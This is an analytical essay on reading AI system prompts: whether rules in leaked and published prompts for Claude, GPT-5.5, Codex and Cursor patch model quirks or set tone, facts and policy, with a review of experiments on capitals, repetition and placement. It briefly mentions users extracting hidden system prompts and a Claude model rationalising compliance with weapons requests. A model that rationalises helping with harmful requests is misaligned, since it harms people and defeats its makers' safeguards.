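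Software had written some of the text too. In 15.8 per cent of the projects, the file showed signs of a command that makes a coding agent draft its own instructions. In another 1.6 per cent, a programming tool had automatically inserted a block of text. The web framework Next.js, for example, adds a warning that its functions may differ from what the model learned in training. This is sensible advice for almost any model, and a project can include it even if its owner never saw a model make a mistake.

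When a model drafts the rules, it may be unclear whether anyone had a reason for a particular line. Wu told Willison that she thought Claude had written the prompt for Claude Code's workflow tool, which coordinates many agents on one job. Someone at Anthropic presumably read and approved the prompt, but a person can approve a sensible-looking rule without knowing of any failure it would prevent.

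The workflow tool is also the nearest thing to a documented case of unused prompt text. Its description is 19,290 characters long, more than all of Claude Code's instructions outside the tool descriptions, and it limits the tool to cases where a user explicitly asks for several agents to work together. Paixão and colleagues found it in a request where the user had typed only "I AM THE USER PROMPT". It took up about a quarter of that request and had no task to apply to. But people do ask for such jobs, so the text is unused most of the time rather than always. To confirm that a passage had never been used, a company would have to search its records of conversations, and it would have little reason to publish the result.

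## When does a rule set a tone or supply a fact?

A law firm's research assistant and a bedtime-story app can run on the same model. The law firm will want formal answers, and the app's maker will want playful ones. If the model's default tone falls in between, both will write rules about tone, even though neither has seen the model do anything wrong.

### One model, two personalities

The two sample personalities in OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 show how much such rules can differ. The steady assistant starts on a request if it is clear enough to attempt, asks only narrow questions, and stops once the user can understand and trust the answer. It matches the user's tone within professional limits. The expressive assistant has "a vivid conversational presence". It is playful when that suits the conversation, asks good questions when a problem is unclear, and offers a point of view instead of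 mirroring the user.

Suppose one company's product uses the first block and another's uses the second, both with the same GPT-5.5 weights. A reader who took each block as a list of corrected faults would conclude from the first that the model rambles and asks people too many questions, and from the second that it is flat, incurious and short of opinions. These conclusions can hardly both be right.

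OpenAI describes GPT-5.5's default style as efficient, direct and task-oriented, and considers this useful in many products. The steady block therefore mostly describes what the model already does, while the expressive block moves it away from its default. OpenAI's notes on the model also say that conversational products may need explicit instructions about warmth. So the expressive block is slight evidence that GPT-5.5 is not especially warm by default, but a company that sells accounting software could be very happy with that default.

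Anthropic's general prompting guide has a similar pair of blocks for how readily a model acts. One has the model make changes by default instead of only suggesting them, and the other has it change nothing until the user clearly tells it to. Anthropic offers them to developers who want more or less initiative from the model, and the choice depends largely on how much damage an unwanted change would do in the product.

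OpenAI also appears to have set the length of answers with a number. In August 2025 a user named Tommy Hughes extracted what seemed to be a hidden system prompt that OpenAI adds when other companies' software calls GPT-5. It set the "desired oververbosity" of the final answer to 3, on a scale from 1 (the bare minimum) to 10 (as much detail as possible). Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, could not confirm the text but suspected it was accurate, partly because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. The setting shows how long OpenAI wanted answers to be, but not whether GPT-5 would have written at 2 or at 8 without it.

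A tone rule can create a quirk even if it wasn't written in response to one. OpenAI chose the "Nerdy" personality as a style, and the model started mentioning goblins because OpenAI rewarded it for adopting that style.

### Facts that training could not supply

No training method could have taught a model today's date, what has happened since its training, or which products its maker now sells, so these gaps are not quirks.

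The position of a line in a system prompt can have an explanation unrelated to the model's behaviour. Anthropic's published prompt for Fable 5.1 has a placeholder that the company's software replaces with the current date and time. Willison notes that it appears only once, a few lines from the end, and that this makes sense for caching. A service can save its processing of the unchanging start of a prompt and reuse it, so putting text that changes often near the end lets the service reuse more.

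Developers usually add rules for using the date. Fable 5.1's prompt gives June 2026 as the end of the model's reliable knowledge. If Claude cannot check a claim about later events, it must neither confirm nor deny it and should direct the user to web search.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that the facts in a prompt can change while the model stays the same. It contains the July, October and November versions of the prompt for Claude Opus 5. The July version lists Fable 5 among the newest models, the October version lists Fable 5.1, and the November version lists Fable 5.2. Opus 5's reliable knowledge cutoff stayed at May 2026 between October and November, because it depends on the model and not, like the product list, on what Anthropic sells.

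All three versions also have a notice about the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic released both on 9 June and suspended access on 12 June to comply with export controls from the US Department of Commerce. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to the notice, these events came after Claude's training data ended, so Claude "knows about them only from this notice". If a user asks, Claude should confirm them matter-of-factly, give a fair account without personal opinions, and point to Anthropic's statement. Willison says the notice is meant to keep Claude from giving incorrect answers about the controls.

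One phrase in the notice, that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened", looks more like a patch for a quirk. Testers may have seen Claude deny it. A model that has never read about an event can say it doesn't know, or it can insist that the event didn't happen. A tendency to insist would be a quirk, unlike the missing knowledge itself. But the phrase may also be there as an exception to the prompt's own rule on later events. Without it, a Claude that followed that rule would refuse to confirm something Anthropic had announced publicly.

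Fable 5.1's September prompt has no such notice. This fits the explanation that the notice supplies information the model lacks, since Fable 5.1's knowledge extends to the end of June and should cover the suspension. It is not conclusive, because that knowledge could still exclude the return of access on 1 July.

Facts in a prompt can also go out of date. In another notice in the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic explains that its safeguards sometimes redirect a question from Fable to Opus 5, and that the user may be confused because "it's very recent!" The July version included that remark, and the November version still included it three and a half months later.

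Some factual rules replace outdated knowledge instead of filling a gap. Claude's prompts direct people with eating disorders to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders because another organisation, NEDA, has permanently disconnected its own. Without this rule, a model might well recommend NEDA, and a tester might have caught it doing so. But any model that learned from text written while NEDA's helpline still worked could make the same mistake, so we can infer little from the rule about how Anthropic trained Claude.

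### The brevity rule in Claude Fable 5.1

A rule such as "be concise" is harder to classify because it may express the operator's taste or restrain a model that writes too much.

Fable 5.1's prompt has Claude keep its responses "focused, brief, and concise to avoid overwhelming the person". Claude should keep disclaimers short and answer a request for an explanation with a high-level summary unless the user specifically wants depth. The prompt ends with a line labelled "tone_preference" that describes Claude's outputs as "reasonably concise". The June prompt for the previous model, given in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), has neither passage, although it allows short replies in casual chat.

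Willison lists the new rule among tweaks to Claude's answering style. Anthropic had already included it, word for word, in the July prompt for Opus 5, more than five weeks before it published the prompt for Fable 5.1. Someone who compared only the two Fable prompts would miss this, and could reasonably go further than Willison and conclude that Fable 5.1 is wordier than Fable 5.

For Opus 5, the rule is very probably a patch, even though it is labelled a preference. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* states that the model's responses to users are longer by default than those of earlier Opus models. Lowering the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks, does not reliably shorten what it writes. Anthropic therefore recommends a conciseness instruction worded almost the same as the rule in its own chat prompt. For long system prompts, it suggests adding a reminder near the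 end, also labelled "tone_preference".

In its general guide, Anthropic describes its latest models as less verbose than their predecessors, with Opus 5 as an exception. It then says Fable 5.1 has "the opposite tendency during agentic work", meaning that it writes fewer updates for the user than Fable 5 did during long tasks that involve tools. Anthropic warns that the agent can go silent for minutes, or finish with a message that covers only its last step. It advises developers to find and delete any old instructions that suppress commentary, which they may have written for more verbose models, before adding anything new.

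Fable 5.1's chat prompt has two lines that seem meant to address this silence, neither of which was in Fable 5's prompt. When Claude makes many tool calls, it can give the user a short update every couple of calls. After the last call it has to state the answer, and "Done." alone does not count as a reply. Both lines make the model write more, although Anthropic also gave it a new rule to write less.

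This doesn't prove that the brevity rule is unnecessary for Fable 5.1. A model can write too little while it works through 40 tool calls and still answer a simple question about houseplants with an essay. A model that is "less verbose than earlier models" may also still be too verbose for somebody reading on a phone. In other new lines of the prompt, Anthropic tells Claude not to cram everything into one output and to make every word add something, which suggests that it was unhappy with how Claude's answers read.

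That complaint may be more about density than length. Breunig calls Fable 5 and Opus 5 terrible writers because they pack curt points into dense paragraphs that read like bulleted lists without the bullets. He partly blames the earlier prompt, which discouraged bullets without giving a reason. If he is right, some of the new style rules may be fixes for the old prompt, and a rule that only cut the word count could make dense writing worse.

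A general preference about length would explain the rule equally well. Anthropic's chat apps let people switch models mid-conversation, so the company has a reason to want answers of similar length from all of them. Suppose it wants about 150 words for an ordinary question, and three models write 300, 180 and 150 words by default. All three could get the same rule, even though the third needs no correction, because the rule describes the length Anthropic wants and not the length the model would otherwise produce.

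Anthropic treats an instruction to reduce length as a matter of taste for one model and as a correction for another. It says Claude Opus 4.8 gives short answers to simple questions and much longer ones to open-ended analysis, and it presents the instruction as meant for products that depend on a certain style. For Opus 5, it presents the instruction as the way to control a model that runs long. Someone who found such an instruction in a company's prompt would need that model's documentation to know which reason was more likely.

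Anthropic most likely wrote the brevity rule for Opus 5 and then carried it over to Fable 5.1, either as a general preference or because it had worked. We can be fairly confident about the first step because Anthropic has described the behaviour and recommended almost the same text as a remedy. The second step is a guess based on dates and matching wording. An ablation would show whether Fable 5.1 needs the rule.

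### Whole manners and single faults

A tone rule usually describes a whole manner in positive terms, while a patch usually picks out one recurring fault. This is because people write tone rules by imagining the assistant they would like, perhaps a warm, patient or formal one, and write patches after reading a bad answer. Fable 5.1's prompt has Claude use "a warm tone, treating people with kindness", which describes a general manner. GPT-5.5's rule about goblins and pigeons is probably a patch, since it is very unlikely to have come from imagining an ideal programmer.

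A reader can use this difference to make a first guess, but there are exceptions in both directions. For example, the brevity rule for Opus 5 describes a whole manner in positive terms, but it is very probably a patch.

Anthropic's advice makes this exception more common. Its guide recommends telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do. For example, a developer who is tired of markdown symbols should ask for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" instead of forbidding the symbols. For Opus 5, Anthropic similarly finds that positive examples of a style tend to work better than prohibitions. A developer who follows this advice will replace a complaint about one fault with a description of good writing, so the prompt will no longer show what the complaint was.

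An operator can also set a manner by forbidding one particular thing. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, built from system instructions written with teachers, scientists and education experts. The instructions, which Willison got ChatGPT to repeat, include "Don't answer homework questions". OpenAI wanted study mode to behave like a patient tutor, and a tutor who does the pupil's homework isn't much help. Read alone, the rule could be mistaken for a correction of a bad habit, but a model that answers homework questions is only doing what the user asked, as with song lyrics.

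A factual rule can look even more like a patch when its reason is missing. Anthropic's guide gives the example "NEVER use ellipses", which suggests a model that overuses them. The guide's improved version explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. This explanation makes it clear that the rule is about the speech engine, and a developer would need it even for a model that rarely used ellipses.

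## Do capitals, absolute words and repetition mark a patch?

A developer who writes "NEVER use bullet points" seems to have had more trouble with bullet points than one who writes "Prefer paragraphs". The developer may have first asked calmly, then switched to capitals when the model kept making lists. A rule that appears three times in one prompt may have a similar history. If so, a reader could find a model's most persistent habits by looking for the most emphatic rules.

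The guess could be wrong in two ways. The developer may have used capitals in the first draft, before any model had ignored the rule. Or a model may have ignored a less emphatic version without having a conflicting habit, because models sometimes lose track of instructions while doing something else.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) measured this kind of forgetting by adding a second task, such as a maths problem, to prompts that contained a formatting instruction. DeepSeek-V3.1 obeyed an instruction to end with an exact phrase 50 points less often when it also had a maths problem to solve. That figure comes from only six test prompts, but across all three models, compliance fell most for instructions about the end of an answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 presumably has no habit of avoiding those closing phrases. A developer who saw this failure might well put the instruction in capitals,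 and a reader would be wrong to infer a quirk from them.

### Capitals written for older models

The best-documented use of capitals is in rules about tools. According to Anthropic's general prompting guide, developers wrote lines such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because models used their tools too rarely. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did, so the same line can make them use the tool too often. Anthropic recommends plain wording instead, such as "Use this tool when...".

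The line began as a patch, but in a prompt for Opus 4.6 it is a leftover. The problem there is overuse of the tool, so someone who took the line as evidence that Opus 4.6 underuses it would be wrong. The capitals may not be the main cause of the overuse, since Anthropic warns that the much calmer "If in doubt, use [tool]" has the same effect.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes a similar case at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Cursor's prompt told the model to "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" and to get the "FULL picture" before replying. This helped older models, which needed prompting to be thorough. GPT-5 was thorough without the instruction, which often made it search repeatedly on small tasks for information it already had. Cursor softened the wording, and GPT-5 then made better decisions about when to search.

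Cursor also found faults in GPT-5 itself. The model wrote too many status updates and summaries, and its code was hard to read because it tended to use single-letter variable names. Cursor dealt with the updates by lowering the setting for answer length, and with the code by adding an instruction that began "Write code for clarity first". That instruction patched a fault in GPT-5 without using capitals for emphasis, while the emphatic rule in the same prompt was for older models.

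Developers have less reason to use emphatic wording with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* warned that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more closely and literally than its predecessors, and that developers would have to adapt some prompts.

### Stakes, house style and precedence

In its guide for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that older prompts often used ALWAYS, NEVER, "must" and "only" to control the model. It now advises developers to keep these words for "true invariants", such as safety rules, required output fields and actions that should never happen. For matters of judgement, such as when to search or ask a question, it advises them to describe how to decide.

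In a prompt that followed this advice, NEVER would mark something the company could not tolerate, not a merely irritating habit. Two of Anthropic's rules from May 2025 fit this pattern. Claude 4's rule on malicious code, which guards against misuse, contains the words "MUST refuse", and the leaked search instructions banned song lyrics "in ANY form". OpenAI's own guide is less consistent. In one of its sample instructions, a coding agent "must always" start with a progress update so that users don't stare at a blank screen.

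Some teams use capitals as a matter of style. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and finds several conventions for emphasis. Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and OpenCode use capitals for words like IMPORTANT and NEVER. Mini-SWE-Agent encloses important text in tags, and Hermes combines capitals with examples of right and wrong behaviour. Two teams with the same worry could therefore write rules that look very different, and a reader who counted capitals would learn more about the teams than about their models.

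Developers also copy emphasis from other products' prompts. Claude Code and OpenCode have almost the same rule, beginning "NEVER commit changes", which tells the agent not to save its work to a project's history unless the user asks. OpenCode's prompt largely matched Claude Code's in June 2025, so OpenCode's developers probably copied the capitals along with the rule. Hermes has a similar rule in lower case. Mistral Vibe's prompt used to have a version of the rule, but now it has instructions on how to commit instead. These products differ mainly in how much they let an agent do by itself, and their makers would have to decide that with any model.

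Capitals can also show which prompt layer has priority. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) quotes Claude Code's introduction to a project's instruction file, which tells the model that these instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex puts the equivalent file under a plain heading and inside a tag. Any model that receives instructions from several people needs to be told whose take priority, so Claude Code's capitals are not evidence of a bad habit in the model.

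### Patches written calmly

Developers have confirmed several patches that don't use capitals for emphasis. OpenAI's goblin rule lists its creatures in lower case. Anthropic's word limits for Opus 4.7 gave two numbers and allowed more words when a task needed them. OpenAI similarly suggests "at most 2 concise sentences" to correct excess length in GPT-5.1. Claude Code's old rule on comments began "In code: default to writing no comments", although older models often got comments wrong.

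The comment rule also shows that capitals may have little to do with the model. Anthropic found conflicting instructions in its staff's requests to Claude Code, including "DO NOT add comments", which means nearly the same thing as the calmly worded rule.

Anthropic's prompting guide is a useful test case because it puts sample instructions next to statements about how Anthropic's models behave. If capitals marked the models' strongest bad habits, the samples with the most capitals would be the ones meant to correct those habits.

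| Subject of the sample | What Anthropic says about its models | Capitals for emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Overcomplicated code | Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to write it | None |
| Deleting files and other actions that are hard to reverse | Opus 4.6 may take them if it has no guidance | None |
| Claims about code the model has not opened | The latest models are less prone to making things up | MUST, BEFORE |
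| Independent tool calls in parallel | The latest models already make most of them this way | NOT |
| Bullet points and heavy formatting | Fable 5.1 formats less than earlier models | DO NOT, NEVER |

If anything, the samples suggest the opposite. Two samples for admitted tendencies are calmly worded, while three for behaviour that has improved or was already good use capitals. Severity doesn't explain the difference, since wrongly deleting a file is much worse than making a list. Anthropic may have written the samples with capitals for earlier models and kept the wording, though it doesn't say when it wrote them. Five samples from one company are too few to establish a rule.

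The word "never" in lower case is even less informative. The goblin rule and the comment rule both use it, but so do many rules that have nothing to do with quirks. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 guide includes a made-up prompt for a clinic with the rule "Never schedule an appointment without explicit patient consent", which a clinic would want no matter how well the model behaved.

The words that follow an absolute rule may be a better sign of whether it is a patch. The goblin rule, the word limits and the ban on planning documents in Claude Code all have an exception that starts with "unless". The malicious-code rule instead applies "even if the person seems to have a good reason". A developer correcting a habit usually doesn't mind the behaviour when the user wants it, whereas a developer guarding against misuse expects the user to want it. This test sometimes fails, as with the rule on commits,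 which contains "unless" but mainly concerns permission.

### Why a rule appears more than once

The goblin rule is one clear case of a repeated rule being a patch. It is a confirmed patch and appears twice in the instructions for GPT-5.5. Claude's leaked prompt, which Breunig read in May 2025, repeatedly reminded Claude not to search for things it already knew. From the repetition, he got the sense that this behaviour was or had been difficult to eliminate.

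Claude Code's prompt repeated its tool guidance because earlier models sometimes needed to read an instruction twice. Anthropic adds that those models could be more likely to follow an instruction near the end of their input than one near the start.

That explanation is about Claude Code, and Breunig was reading the prompt for Anthropic's chat app, but the models were from a similar period. Breunig noticed that many tool instructions were outside the tool definitions. He thought this was ordinary program design, with the definition written for any product that uses the tool and the rest of the prompt covering what is specific to the chat app. Two people who describe the same tool for different purposes will easily repeat each other.

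His reading of the search reminders could still be right, because they all discourage unnecessary searches. If the repeats came only from the way Anthropic divided the prompt, we would expect them to cover many subjects. Somebody evidently cared about this one. But a search also costs money and keeps the user waiting, so a company could repeat the reminder even if the model searched only slightly too often.

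Other repetition happens by accident when files are combined. Claude Code and Codex both combine a user's personal instruction file with the project's file in one message. If a programmer writes "run the tests before you finish" in both files, the model receives that instruction twice.

Separately maintained instruction files often overlap. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) compares 386 pairs of corresponding sections in such files. The guidance diverged in 62 pairs (16.1 per cent) and was at least compatible in the rest. A tool that loaded both files would often give the model much the same advice twice, in slightly different words, and a reader who saw only the combined text could mistake the repetition for insistence.

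Software can also insert the same text repeatedly. Codex has a command that sets a goal and keeps the agent working until it reaches the goal or runs out of its budget. Willison found that the command seems to rely mainly on two prompt files, which Codex automatically adds at the end of a turn, so the record of a long job could contain many copies of a passage that somebody wrote once.

### Experiments on emphasis, repetition and position

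Researchers have tested whether capitals, absolute words and repetition make models more likely to follow a rule. The results cannot show why a developer used them in a particular prompt, but they affect how strongly these features suggest that a rule is a patch. If capitals reliably improved compliance, a sensible developer would use them for any important rule, including one from a lawyer, so they would be weaker evidence of a patch.

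Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, changed only the letter case of text given to 13 models. They capitalised the part of a passage that contained the answer and measured attention, the weights that determine how much each word influences what the model computes next. In Qwen2.5-7B, attention to the capitalised words rose by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 1.85 points when the surrounding text was in lower case. Across ordinary text models, the average gain was as high as 8.95 points. In text models that reason before they answer, accuracy typically changed by less than half a point.

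Those capitals pointed to the right answer, which a capitalised rule does not do, so the gains could be much smaller for rules. The result for reasoning models is probably more relevant to current assistants, because Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 always think before they answer. However, the two text reasoning models the researchers tested were far smaller than these assistants.

Mittal tested a capitalised heading on actual instructions. The new prompts began with "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION:" and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. Compliance rose to between 90 and 100 per cent, with average gains of 12.7 to 17.7 points for the three models. But the capitals may have contributed little, because the heading and the reminder always appeared together and the new prompts also dropped the writing task that had come with the original instruction. The models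 had mostly complied with bans on commas or particular words without any emphasis, so capitals could improve compliance only slightly for rules of this kind, which system prompts often contain.

Adding emphatic words without other changes seems to do very little. *One Step at a Time* (2026) rewrote written procedures for AI agents using the keywords MUST, SHOULD and MAY, which engineers use in internet standards. It also specified which tool to use at each step, set thresholds for decisions and covered unusual cases. With the rewritten procedures, DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 61 to 83 per cent across 12 domains. In early experiments, inserting the keywords alone produced a negligible improvement.

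The strength of a rule's verb greatly affects whether some models comply. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) compares "must", "should" and "recommend" in rules with fines of various sizes attached. GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 almost always complied, whichever verb was used. Grok's and DeepSeek's compliance collapsed when the wording was weaker than a command. A developer who builds on several models therefore has a reason to write "must" everywhere.

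Developers also have a reason to leave out qualifications. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 followed 78.0 per cent of direct instructions and 64.2 per cent of conditional ones. Adding a reason made no real difference, as it followed 77.2 per cent of those instructions. Conditional instructions may do worse partly because the model has to judge whether the condition applies, but a developer who compares the two forms could still choose the absolute one simply because the model follows it more often.

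Prohibitions had no such advantage. Two of the models in that study, Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b, followed them significantly less often than direct instructions. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) asked models for an exact number of items and found that a version with NEVER did worse than a positive instruction, though better than one of the versions with "avoid". Moving the number later in a positive instruction lowered scores by 18.2 points, nearly as much as the 20.5 points lost with the worst wording. So capitals and prohibitions don't reliably make models follow a rule.

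Emphasis has a stronger effect when it marks which of two conflicting instructions takes priority. *Control Illusion* (2025) found that explicitly marking the priority instruction raised obedience to that instruction from 44.3 to 76.8 per cent in Claude and from 36.6 to 71.4 per cent in GPT-4o. These models are old, but the result supports the idea that Claude Code's OVERRIDE could be useful.

Repetition helps most when a model answers immediately. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), sending the whole prompt twice improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and made none worse. Padding the prompt with dots to the same length did not help. In *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), repeating the question to Qwen2.5-32B raised scores by an average of 3.09 points when the prompt demanded a direct answer, but by 0.67 points with default prompts.

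Those experiments repeated the question, whereas *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (Lavrenko, 2026) repeated only the instruction, which is closer to what happens in a system prompt. Seven models answered 300 medical questions using eight headings in a fixed order, with copies of the instruction in the system prompt, before the question, after it, or in a combination of these places. On average, two copies raised the share of answers that passed all eight checks from 90.2 to 93.2 per cent. The share of correct answers stayed at 60.2 per cent.

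The position of the copies mattered about as much as their number. One copy in the system prompt gave 88.8 per cent, and one just before the question gave 92.6 per cent. The best arrangement, with one copy in the system prompt and another after the question, reached 94.5 per cent, and a third copy did not improve on this. Even when the automatic checks preferred the answer from the prompt with two copies, a person who didn't know which answer was which could not tell them apart in 20 of 30 pairs.

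Stating a rule twice can even work less well than stating it once in a good place. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) placed the same formatting rule in different parts of a software specification. Models followed it 23 per cent of the time when it was in a closing paragraph, 42 per cent when it was in a table row, and 34 per cent when it was in both. Without the rule, the output still complied 19 per cent of the time.

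Position by itself has no consistent effect. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that models follow the first rules in a long list almost perfectly and miss more and more of the later ones. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tried five positions in a 250-line file for Claude Code and found no detectable effect, although the data could not rule out a small one. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) moved a block of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message. Compliance rose by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku, fell by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and did not clearly change for Claude Sonnet 5.

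Emphasis and repetition did not need a quirk to have an effect in any of these experiments. McMillan's rule, for example, required the comment "@tracked" at the start of every function. Without the rule, Claude wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions, which was not a fault. A developer who wanted the comment and tested several versions of the rule would keep whichever worked best. If that version had capitals, they would be in the prompt because it tested best, not because Claude had a bad habit.

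### How much the clues are worth

A clue's value depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the clue appears when one explanation is true than when another is. Nobody has measured this ratio for capitals, but an invented example shows why the rest of the prompt matters.

An emphatic rule can be much stronger evidence of a patch when it is the only one in a prompt than when it is one of dozens. Suppose a prompt has 100 rules, of which 30 are patches, and its author uses capitals in 10 per cent of the patches and 2 per cent of the other rules. The likelihood ratio is 5, and a rule in capitals has a 68 per cent chance of being a patch. If the author instead uses capitals in 60 per cent of the patches and 50 per cent of the other rules, the ratio is only 1.2 and the chance is 34 per cent, slightly above the 30 per cent for a rule picked at random.

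In either prompt, a lack of capitals barely changes the chance that a rule is a patch. With the calm author, the chance falls from 30 per cent, before the reader looks at the wording, to 28 per cent. This fits the confirmed cases, in which developers wrote patches for goblins, long answers and bad comments without using capitals.

Even in a calm prompt, a rule may be emphasized because of its stakes. If the only capitals are in a rule about self-harm, the danger explains them well enough that they are only weak evidence of a patch. Capitals that appear only in a rule about semicolons are stronger evidence, because almost nobody would add them as a precaution. Unless a semicolon would break other software or the line came from an older prompt, the developer was probably reacting to a model that overused semicolons.

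Repeating a rule in separately written layers is almost no evidence of a patch, because the writers may not have known about each other. Repetition within one layer is better evidence that somebody cared about the rule, but still not that the model had a habit. The strongest evidence of a habit is a second version that closes a gap in the first, as in Anthropic's old rule against "Certainly", which also listed other affirmations. A developer is unlikely to think of such an addition without having seen the model get around the original rule.

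## What does the behaviour named in a rule reveal about its purpose?

Readers can often learn more about a rule's purpose from the behaviour it describes than from how firmly it is worded. They can start by asking what has to happen in a conversation before the rule matters.

Some rules name a behaviour that could appear in response to any request. In its February 2026 prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic told Claude to avoid emotes and actions inside asterisks, such as a stage direction that it is smiling, unless the user asked for them. If a stage direction appears when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet, the request didn't prompt it. The tendency is the model's own, and a rule like this is probably a patch for it.

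Other rules matter only when a user makes a particular kind of request. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, describes a popular trick of forcing a model to answer a controversial question with yes or no in order to screenshot the reply. The Opus 4.7 prompt lets Claude decline to give a one-word answer and explain why. A model that replied "yes" would only be following the user's instructions, so this rule looks like a precaution against embarrassment.

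A rule can also depend on an event in the outside world, as with the line telling Claude that Donald Trump is president. Willison says that Opus 4.6 would have denied this without the line, because of its knowledge cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won in 2020. That explanation fits an older model better. The prompt that Breunig read in May 2025 gives Claude's knowledge cutoff as October 2024, but the Opus 4.6 prompt gives it as the end of May 2025, four months after the inauguration. For Opus 4.6, the line may have been left over from an earlier prompt, or it may have been a fix for a model that was unsure who was president despite its later cutoff.

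### Faults that only some users see

A request that few people make can still expose a fault in the model. Some system prompt rules about suicide, self-harm and harmful requests correct such faults, although a reader would naturally take them for policy. Anthropic found in testing that some of Fable 5 and Mythos 5's responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm had got worse, and it says that updates to the chat app's system prompt largely dealt with this. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and that the safety instructions in the chat app's prompt improved its handling of them.

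The wording of a rule sometimes reveals its purpose. In January 2026, the prompt for Opus 4.5 ruled out information for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In February, Anthropic added to the Opus 4.6 version that Claude should not "rationalize compliance" by pointing out that the information is public or by assuming that the user is a researcher. The addition addresses the excuses a model makes for helping, rather than what a user might want. Somebody at Anthropic may have read those excuses in Claude's answers, though an experienced tester could also have guessed them.

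A rule about rude users may also address a fault in the model. Fable 5.1's prompt discourages Claude from apologising excessively or becoming submissive when a user abuses it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Internal Philosopher Claims Claude Shows Signs of 'Anxiety'* reports Amanda Askell's view that newer Claude models expect criticism when they have barely started a task, and so hedge and apologise too much. If she is right, Claude does some of this with polite users too, and the rule partly corrects a habit.

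### The rule against "genuinely"

Fable 5.1's prompt has Claude avoid saying "genuinely", "honestly" or "straightforward". The reason given in the next sentence, which Willison quotes, is that Claude is honest by default and these modifiers "come off as disingenuous".

A rule against the words "honestly" and "straightforward" can apply to any request. If a user asks how to fix a dripping tap, Claude might reply that honestly, it's a straightforward job, though the user didn't ask for either word. The words are legal and harmless, and the rule doesn't supply a missing fact. The remaining explanations are that the rule is a patch for a trained habit, a preference about tone, or text carried over from another prompt.

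The choice of words suggests that the rule is a patch. If a writer at Anthropic had listed words that make a speaker sound insincere, without looking at anything Claude had written, they would have thought of "frankly", "truly" and "to be honest" early. They probably wouldn't have thought of "straightforward", because it often just means easy, and Anthropic's stated reason for the rule barely applies to it. The word makes more sense on a list compiled from Claude's answers.

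Anthropic also doesn't seem to object to the word "genuinely" itself. It uses the word in one of the main aims of its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have. The Opus 4.7 prompt also has Claude ask for details upfront only when a request is "genuinely unanswerable" without them. A company that disliked the word would probably have avoided it in both places, so it is more likely that Claude was using it too often.

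In *Evolution of Claude System Prompts*, the blogger jsynowiec instead interprets the ban as a deliberate choice of persona, on the grounds that only Sonnet's prompt had it. But the prompt for Opus 4.6 had the same ban 12 days before Sonnet 4.6's did. Anthropic could still have wanted both models to have the same manner, but the ban doesn't show that Anthropic was giving Sonnet a distinct one.

Willison describes the rule as addressing a common complaint about Claude's style. In June 2026, the blogger slhck listed "honest" among Claude's irritating word choices. *Models learn how value words are used not what they mean* describes Claude's habit of opening with "I have to be honest..." in places that had nothing to do with honesty. The last two complaints are about "honest", which is not one of the three words Anthropic banned, so they suggest that the habit extended beyond those words.

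Nobody seems to have published a count of those words in Fable 5.1's answers. In a forum post about earlier models, Hillebrandt says that Claude kept using them after Anthropic added the ban and that his own quick tests seemed to confirm this, but he gives no rates. If the words did keep appearing despite the ban, that is good evidence of a habit in those models.

Hillebrandt suspects that the constitution caused Claude's frequent use of "genuinely", since it is among the words that stand out there compared with ordinary English. He admits that the theory isn't fully worked out. The influence could also run the other way, if a Claude model that already used the word often helped to draft the document.

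Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained the rule outside the prompt. Its *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* lists seven ways in which the model behaves differently from Fable 5, including denser prose but not overuse of these words. The omission is weak evidence about whether the model overuses them, because a list of differences would leave out a habit that both models shared.

The rule's history makes it harder to tell which model the rule was for. The February ban for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 listed the same three words in the same order and included no reason, while Fable 5's prompt had no such line. Anthropic had therefore known about the words for nearly seven months when it released Fable 5.1. This makes Breunig's guess that someone reported the problem too late for training less likely than his other guess, that the habit was hard to train out.

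Given this history, the list may describe Opus 4.6 more accurately than Fable 5.1. But somebody put it in Fable's prompt and wrote a reason for it, which they would be unlikely to do if the new model rarely used these words. The rule is very probably a patch for some Claude model, and probably for Fable 5.1 as well.

### Which details count

The "genuinely" rule is specific, but so are many rules that don't come from a model's habits. The copyright section of Fable 5.1's prompt gives a cut-off year, mentions the Italian libretto of a Puccini aria, and names several ways of drawing with code, including pictures made of typed characters. A lawyer could have written all of this without reading any of Claude's answers.

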